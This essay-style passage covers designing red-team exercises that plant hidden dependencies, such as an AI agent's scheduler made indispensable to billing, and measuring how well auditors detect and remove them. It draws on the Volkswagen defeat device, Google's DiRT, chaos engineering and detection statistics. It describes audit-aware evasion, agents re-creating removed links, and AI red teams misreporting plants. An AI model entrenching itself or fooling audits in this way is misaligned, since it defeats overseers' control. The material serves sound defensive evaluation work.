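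Volkswagen had the highest level of knowledge in the table. It knew the procedure exactly and could run the same test in its own laboratory. Running the test on random dates or on more cars would not have helped, because the software could recognise the test every time. The standard test could still find ordinary faults, such as a broken exhaust filter, so its average sensitivity may have been good even though its sensitivity to this software was zero.

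Engineers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy when they measured emissions on the road. Thompson, Carder and colleagues drove three diesel cars fitted with portable measuring equipment over five routes in California, which covered motorways, cities and hills (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). Slides by West Virginia University (2019) identify the cars as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The Jetta and the Passat also went through the standard test at a laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator.

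| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road | Nitrogen oxides in the standard laboratory test |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit | Just over a third of the limit |
| BMW X5 | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit in the hills | No result in the report |

The BMW served as a rough control. Its results outside the hills made it unlikely that faulty equipment or ordinary traffic explained the two Volkswagens' high readings. But in the hills the BMW also exceeded the limit by a wide margin, so a high reading on one route did not prove cheating.

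The comparison between road and laboratory was more informative. A car with broken emission controls should fail in both places, but these two passed in the laboratory. The engineers had also checked all three cars for fault codes and found none. A warm engine normally produces less nitrogen oxide than a cold one, so the road tests, which started warm, should have given better results than the laboratory test, which includes a cold start.

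Still, the road test did not show excess emissions under all conditions. On a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, the Passat's emissions averaged six times the limit but stayed below it on some flat stretches at a steady motorway speed. A single short drive on such a road could have missed the problem.

Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars they had tested, but their measurements led EPA and the California regulator to investigate. In September 2015, after the agencies demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained defeat devices, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* adds that the company disclosed a second set of engine settings meant to run only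 during certification tests. The road tests showed that the cars behaved differently, but only the investigation identified the cause.

The study was small, receiving about $69,000 of a proposed budget of about $194,000, and luck played a major role, according to the university's slides. Nobody had set out to find a defeat device. The engineers found the excess emissions because they measured the cars in ordinary use, where the software had no standard test to recognise.

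Within a week of accusing Volkswagen, EPA wrote to manufacturers on 25 September 2015 that it was adding evaluations designed to look for defeat devices, as The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015) reports. Such an announcement can deter cheating in the way Maschler's theory describes, as long as manufacturers cannot predict the particular test.

Auditors of a computer system can similarly check whether services call one another the same way during the audit as in logs from ordinary weeks, provided the agents running on the system cannot alter those logs. They can also take some measurements without telling the operators or the agents.

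### What an exercise should report

A single detection rate cannot show whether an audit would withstand an adversary who knows how it works. A report on an exercise should therefore give separate rates for red teams that knew the audit procedure and red teams that did not, and describe what each team knew.

To measure average sensitivity, the referee draws the kind and place of each plant at random from a list. The report has to include the list, because the average depends on it. If the referee in the three-place example added seven more places with 90% sensitivity, the average with every place inspected would rise from 53% to 79%, but an informed red team would still escape 90% of the time.

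For the other rate, the red team chooses the plants it thinks the auditors are least likely to find. Before the audit, it records its choice and its estimate of the chance of detection, so that the referee can later check how well it judged. If auditors find 10% of these plants, the true worst-case rate is probably 10% or lower, because a more skilful red team might have chosen plants that were harder to find. The referee should report the false positive rate alongside both sensitivities.

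The report should state which of the five levels of knowledge the red team had and for how long. A sentence like "The red team had read the audit policy and last year's findings but could not run the scanner" is enough for most readers. If the audit was random, the report should state the odds and whether the red team knew them.

An organisation with enough plants can divide the red team into two groups, give both the written policy, and let only one test its plants against a copy of the audit. If auditors find 10% of that group's plants and 40% of the other's, access to the copy makes a large difference, and the organisation has good reason to restrict it. If the rates are about the same, restricting access would probably achieve little, and improving the checks would be better.

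The organisation can publish both rates without publishing the list of plants that the auditors missed. The people who run the audit need the full list to improve their procedure. Until they have improved it, anyone else who sees the list knows where the audit is weakest.

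## How to build an exercise that plants dependencies and tests their removal

An auditor can work out from records that billing starts only through an agent's scheduler, but someone has to switch the scheduler off to learn how much disruption its removal causes. Engineers have tested accidental dependencies this way for twenty years, by deliberately shutting down parts of working systems. They have no list of planted dependencies to check their results against, but their methods for shutting things down safely also suit planted dependencies.

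### What controlled shutdowns have exposed

Google's engineers founded a programme called Disaster Recovery Testing (DiRT) in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. Once a year, for several days, they cause failures in critical systems and see what stops working. *Weathering the Unexpected*, an article about the programme, describes its first major outage, in which the testers shut down the main servers that managed Google's source code. The shutdown exposed several critical functions that relied on those servers and had no copy elsewhere.

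A later test simulated an earthquake near Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. The testers took down a data centre that housed internal systems. Some teams moved their services to their own workstations, but this didn't help because the testers had also disconnected the headquarters. Losing the data centre also disrupted the login systems in ways that many had not foreseen, which locked most teams out of their workstations.

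People turned out to be dependencies too. Offices in other regions were supposed to take over urgent alerts, but redirecting the alerts required a system that the simulated earthquake had affected. The approvals system moved successfully to another site but was useless there, because all the approvers were in Mountain View and only they could change the list of approvers. A scan of settings would probably have missed both problems.

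DiRT deliberately excludes key experts and managers from its tests, and a removal test should sometimes do the same. If the only engineer who knows how to start an invoice run by hand is on holiday, billing depends on the scheduler much more than the written instructions suggest. In the first drill of Google's emergency communications plan, only one person found the plan and joined the right conference call. In the next drill, more than 100 people found it, but the line could hold only 40.

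Netflix engineers made controlled failure a routine part of their work, a practice they call chaos engineering. In *Chaos Engineering* (2017), they define it as experimenting on a distributed system to build confidence that it can withstand turbulent conditions in real use. One of their tools, Chaos Monkey, terminates virtual machines at random. Another makes requests between services fail to test whether the rest of the system still works. The second tool would be better at finding the billing link. If the scheduler runs on several machines, Chaos Monkey could terminate one without delaying any invoices, but if the scheduler's calls to billing failed, the invoices would stop that night.

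Some dependencies appear only when two components fail together. If Google's testers had shut down only the data centre, the services that teams moved to their workstations might have kept running. A system with 40 components has 780 possible pairs, so testing one pair a night would take more than two years. Engineers have to choose the likely pairs from a dependency map or from past incidents.

Shutdowns also do damage. DiRT has caused accidental outages and sometimes lost Google revenue, and each event takes hundreds of staff several days. Google requires each test to have a technical review and a plan for undoing it, and a central command centre monitors all the tests and can reverse them. A team that knows its service would fail can say so beforehand. Google then leaves the service running and counts it as failed, but no team can claim a pass without taking the test. An exercise can adopt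 the same rule. If the finance systems team admits that billing would stop without the scheduler, the referee can record the dependency without causing an outage.

### A copy of the system

Chaos engineers disagree about where to run such tests. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025) reviews their arguments and concludes that live systems are generally preferable if the engineers can control the faults they inject, because test environments behave differently. That conclusion applies to weaknesses the company already has. A planted dependency adds a new one, so the case for using a copy is much stronger. Planting in a live system also requires consent from its owner and from someone who can speak for the auditors.

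The owner therefore builds a full copy with invented customers. The copy needs stand-ins for outside services such as the bank, or a test invoice could reach a real person. A complete copy is sometimes impossible. *FIRE* (2026), which describes a platform for testing changes on realistic traffic, distinguishes dependencies that can be isolated from those that can only be monitored, and adds that engineers sometimes have to limit which machines the test traffic can reach. The owner should plant dependencies only in parts that can be isolated.

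*Weathering the Unexpected* warns that a test environment's configuration may differ significantly from the live one. The referee should give the auditors a list of the known differences, because they might otherwise mistake a stand-in bank for a planted dependency.

Before anyone plants a dependency, the referee measures normal operation. *Chaos Engineering* (2024), a review with the same title as the Netflix paper, calls this defining a steady state, which engineers compare with the system's behaviour during and after a fault. For billing, the steady state might be 5,000 invoices between two and three in the morning. The referee then stops the scheduler in the untouched copy and notes what breaks. Without this first shutdown, nobody could later tell failures caused by the planted dependency from those caused by dependencies that already existed.

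### Plants, controls and oddities

For a removal test, the red team also has to record how to remove each plant safely. Once a plant is in place, the referee stops the relevant component to confirm that the plant works. In Hack-a-Vote, auditors may have misunderstood one plant because it was faulty. An AI red team could also report a plant it never managed to create, so the record should be based on the state of the system rather than the red team's claims.

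Once the record is complete, the referee seals it, for example by giving its hash to a third party, so that nobody can edit it unnoticed after seeing the audit results.

The clean controls have to show the same recent activity as the systems with planted dependencies. If the red team edits thirty systems on one day and nobody edits the other thirty, an auditor can tell the two groups apart by the date of the last change without understanding any of the systems. Each control should therefore receive a harmless change of about the same size on the same day. No auditor should see both a planted system and its clean copy, because comparing them would reveal the plant.

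The referee also adds oddities that have a good explanation an auditor can find. For example, one control might contain a report service that starts through the agent's scheduler, as billing does, but keeps its own timer as a backup and has its owner's written approval. An auditor who calls this an engineered dependency has raised a false alarm. Without such oddities, auditors could score well by flagging every link to the scheduler.

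The plants should range from easy to hard, or the exercise can't distinguish a good audit from a mediocre one. An administrator account missing from the baseline can be the easy case. A link visible only by comparing two dependency maps is harder, and a dependency that matters only at the end of the month is harder still. The red team may misjudge the difficulty, so it helps to try the plants on a few auditors who won't take part in the exercise.

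### A fixed budget and three scores

A month-long audit will usually find more than a day-long one, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without knowing how long the audit ran. The referee fixes the working hours, the tools, the spending on AI models and the number of components that auditors may shut down. AI auditors need their own limits. Dreadnode's *Ares*, a program in which some AI agents attack a test network while others investigate, stops an investigating agent after 75 steps by default. The referee should also record when each finding came in, so that the owner can see whether the auditors found anything in the last ten hours.

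Auditors give every system three answers, which the referee scores separately.

| Score | What the auditors submit | What counts as success in the billing case |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | The probability that the system contains a plant | A higher probability than they give to clean systems |
| Identification | The plant's place, what depends on it, and a way to fix it | Naming billing and the scheduler, and stating that billing has no other way to start |
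| Removal | A working system without the plant | The scheduler is off, invoices go out on time, and no recorded part of the plant remains |

A finding that "too many jobs rely on the scheduler" earns partial credit for identification, but a complaint about the encryption of the scheduler's messages earns none, even if it is correct.

All auditors should attempt the removal, including those who missed the plant, because otherwise the removal figures would cover only the most skilled. The referee can randomly split those who missed it into two groups, giving one the sealed entry for the plant and the other only an order to switch off the scheduler. The difference in disruption between the groups shows how much identifying the plant helps. The failed invoices harm nobody if the exercise runs on a copy of the system.

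### Taking out the scheduler

Suppose a team knows about the billing link. It first writes down what it expects to stop and how it will reverse its changes if something goes wrong. It then restores billing's own timer, cancelling the scheduler's billing job before switching the timer on, because every customer would receive two invoices if both started the invoice run. After billing has run once by itself, the team deletes the message queue, the permission to use it and the network connection, and then shuts down the scheduler.

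The scheduler has to stay off long enough to cover infrequent jobs, since some run only at the end of the month. In a copy, the referee can move the clock forward instead of waiting. If the agent is still running, the referee also watches whether it recreates the link, because CISA's red team reinstalled its access while administrators were searching for it.

The referee then repeats the shutdown from the start of the exercise and checks how the system behaves. A scan isn't enough, since a repair can stop a scanner from flagging the flaw without fixing it. The invented figures below illustrate what the costs might be.

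| Cost of removing the scheduler | Clean copy | Copy with the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Downtime | None | Invoices seven hours late on one night |
| Staff hours | 6 | 17 |
| Services broken | None | Billing and payment reminders |
| Parts of the plant left behind | Not applicable | 1 of 4, the permission to use the queue |

Removing the scheduler would have taken six hours without the plant, so the plant added eleven hours, which measures how much it entrenched the agent. The leftover permission breaks nothing today, but it would make the link easier to rebuild, so this removal fails under the strict rule even though the invoices are going out.

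Counting downtime also stops a team from winning by switching everything off. Garside, writing for the software company Elastic, describes a military exercise in which a neutral white team includes system availability in the score. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) pits AI agents against each other as attackers and defenders, requires that services stay available, and notes that such tests are still rare.

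A 2026 student competition suggests that removing a planted program early can keep services running. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) reports that members of the red team directed AI agents as they attacked. According to *nccdc nationals 2026*, an account by a member of the red team, the attackers planted the same malicious program on every team's network. One team removed it before the red team activated it, and was the only team to stay up when almost every other service on the scoreboard failed, though six or seven of its own services were already down for other reasons. Planting the same program on every network allows a fair comparison between teams but gives little evidence of how they would handle a different one.

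### What a perfect score proves

If auditors find all ten plants in an exercise, their measured sensitivity is 100%, but their true sensitivity may be much lower. An audit with true sensitivity *s* finds all of *n* independent plants with probability *s*ⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of *s* at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

*s* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

For ten plants, this gives 74%. An audit that misses a quarter of plants would still find all ten in about one of every eighteen exercises.

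| Plants found | 95% lower bound on sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 9 of 10 | 61% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% |
| 30 of 30 | 90% |
| 29 of 30 | 85% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |

One missed plant lowers the bound by 13 percentage points with ten plants and by about five with thirty. An owner needs 59 plants and no misses to claim a sensitivity of at least 95%.

The calculation assumes that the plants are all different. The bound applies only to plants like those in the exercise, so an exercise with thirty planted accounts doesn't measure how well the audit finds dependencies.

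A small number of clean controls also leaves the false positive rate uncertain. If 30 controls produce no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 9.5%, or about 950 false alarms in an audit of 10,000 clean systems. Similarly, if ten removal attempts break no service, the true failure rate could still be up to 26%.

### Estimating the faults that nobody planted

Auditors will also find real faults, and a method called error seeding uses the plants to estimate how many they missed. Suppose the red team plants 20 faults. The auditors find 12 of them, along with 6 real faults that nobody planted. If they find real faults as easily as planted ones, they have found 60% of both, so the system had

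6 × 20 / 12 = 10

real faults, of which 4 remain.

Even if that assumption holds, the estimate is rough. Finding 12 out of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate between 36% and 81%, so the total could be from 7 to 17. That range doesn't account for the role of chance in finding the six.

The larger danger is that the assumption is false. The next table holds the exercise results constant and varies only how well hidden the real faults are.

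| Share of real faults that the auditors find | Real faults in the system | Still unfound |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, the same as for plants | 10 | 4 |
| 40% | 15 | 9 |
| 20% | 30 | 24 |
| 10% | 60 | 54 |

The auditors would find 12 plants and 6 real faults in every row, so they can't tell from the exercise which row describes their system. If the real faults are harder to find than the plants, error seeding underestimates how many real faults there are. This is likely when a hurried red team plants obvious faults in a system that earlier audits have already cleared of obvious ones. An adversary who knows what the audit misses can make the estimate even worse by choosing those faults.

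Making a separate estimate for each kind of fault helps somewhat. Suppose the 20 plants were 10 accounts, all found, and 10 dependencies, of which the auditors found 2. If the 6 real faults they found were 4 accounts and 2 dependencies, the estimates are 4 accounts and 2 × 10 / 2 = 10 dependencies. The total is then 14 real faults, instead of the 10 estimated by pooling both kinds, and all 8 of the unfound ones are dependencies. With only two planted dependencies found, the estimate for dependencies is little more than a guess, but it still gives the auditors good reason to look for more of them.

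### People miss more when there is less to find

Auditors encounter targets more often in an exercise where half the systems contain a plant than in ordinary work, and this affects how they search. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported that people searching for a target in pictures miss it more often when it is rare. Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015) summarise the finding in *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation* and note that people also decide faster that nothing is there when targets are rare.

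Later experiments have repeated the result many times. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that changing only how often the target appears can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30–40%. Radiologists and airport security officers, whose targets are very rare, show a pattern similar to that of novices. In North America, three or four of every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

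Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Caruso and colleagues describe a consistent finding that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they say one is present, while their ability to tell targets from other objects hardly changes. In a study of 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues attributed most misses to wandering attention (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026). The two causes would need different remedies, since shorter sessions might help an auditor whose mind wanders but not one who has learned to expect to find nothing.

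If auditors become more reluctant to report a plant, they raise fewer false alarms but also detect fewer plants. Suppose they have 80% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate in an exercise, and these drop to 60% and 2% in ordinary work, where 1% of systems contain a plant. In ordinary work, 23% of the systems they flag would then contain a plant, instead of the 14% expected from the exercise rates. Anyone who looked only at the share of flags that were confirmed would think the auditors were more reliable than expected, even though they would miss 40% of plants instead of 20%.

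These experiments mostly use pictures that a person views for a few seconds, whereas an auditor might spend a week tracing calls between services, so the size of the effect may not carry over to configuration audits. The concern is with the people who read a scanner's warnings, since boredom doesn't affect the scanner itself.

Making plants rare in the exercise would avoid the problem but require many audits. Thirty plants at a prevalence of 1% would take 3,000 audits.

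Most attempts to correct the effect have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned at once whether they were right improved detection of rare targets. That change also increased false alarms.

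In another experiment, researchers asked people to pick the object that most resembled a target instead of asking whether a target was present. The effect vanished, but people now picked an object in every picture. When other researchers added a second question, whether the chosen object really was a target, the effect returned. These results are a good reason to ask auditors, on the audit form, to name the most suspicious dependency in every system, even if they think the system is clean. The referee can then see whether they looked at the right dependency and dismissed it.

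### Planted images at airports

Many countries require airports to plant false targets in routine baggage screening. A system called Threat Image Projection inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real traveller's bag. If the screener reports it, the system immediately reveals that the image was false. Managers track each screener's results, and screeners whose monthly scores fall below the standard have to take further training.

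Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among shapes like an L. One in ten of 250 pictures contained a T, and the students never learned whether their answers were right. For half the students, the researchers scattered 50 extra pictures through the task, each with a T that they pointed out afterwards. The other students got one block of 50 extra pictures, half of which contained a T. Both methods raised the share of real targets found, and false alarms stayed below 2.2% throughout, without the rise that followed the earlier bursts.

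When people had to look for both a T and an O, the planted targets mainly helped them find whichever letter the researchers planted more often. A company that keeps planting administrator accounts may therefore train its auditors to find accounts without improving their search for dependencies.

Telling people the right answer after every case can make them miss rare targets more often. This happened in several of the studies that Caruso and colleagues discuss, perhaps because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. A referee should reveal the planted cases promptly but need not tell auditors they were right about every clean system.

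Airport screening also offers a way to run tests without altering what is being inspected. The image of a gun is added to the X-ray picture of a real bag, and nothing is put in the bag itself. A company could similarly add an invented administrator to the list of accounts that its auditors receive, or an invented link to their dependency map, without changing the live system. The referee has to reveal the plant before anyone acts on it. An auditor who checks the live system will find that the account doesn't exist, which ends the test but is what a careful auditor should do. This method can measure suspicion and identification during routine work, year-round and at a realistic prevalence. It can't test removal, because the live system contains no plant to remove.

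### Replaying the same attack

An owner who reruns the exercise to check whether a change improved the audit can be misled if the second set of plants is easier or harder to find than the first. Suppose auditors find 90% of easy plants and 30% of hard ones. If the first exercise has 5 easy plants and 15 hard ones, they find 9 of 20 on average. If the second has 15 easy and 5 hard, they find 15. The score rises from 45% to 75%, although the auditors are no better than before. AI red teams make such differences between exercises more likely because they seldom attack the same way twice.

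In Dreadnode's program *Ares*, red-team agents with seven specialised roles attack a test network, choosing their next steps based on what they discover, while blue-team agents with four roles investigate the logs. The program then matches the attackers' actions to the defenders' detections and scores the coverage. Because the score depends on what the attackers did in that run, it can rise from one run to the next because the defence improved or because the attack was easier.

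To tell whether a difference in results comes from the audit or the attack, the referee saves the system's state and logs from one attack, then replays them to the old and new versions of the audit at the original pace. Both versions get the same evidence, so the attack can't explain a difference in their results. An AI auditor may still give different answers to the same input, so the referee should run each version on every recording several times.

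The referee then needs to look only at the plants that one version found and the other missed. Suppose there are six, and the new version found all of them. If the versions were equally good, the chance of this would be 1 in 64.

A recording doesn't respond to what auditors do, so if they switch off the scheduler halfway through, the recorded agent carries on as though the scheduler were still running. Replay is therefore suited to testing whether auditors suspect and identify a planted dependency. To test removal, the referee restores a saved copy of the whole system for each team to change, so that every team starts from the same point.

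Auditors who have seen an attack before may remember the answer. Dreadnode's *DreadGOAD* can generate copies of a test network with new random names and the same possible routes of attack. This keeps an auditor from relying on the memory that the culprit was a machine called "finance-02", but the auditor may still remember that billing depended on the scheduler. Human auditors should therefore see each recording only once, and an AI auditor that has improved itself on some recordings needs different ones for its final test.

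A better score on old recordings also doesn't prove that the audit will work on new attacks, so an owner needs to test it on both. The same recordings show whether the audit improved, and fresh attacks show whether the improvement extends beyond them. NVIDIA describes testing detection rules in an isolated environment on attack runs that started from independent random seeds.
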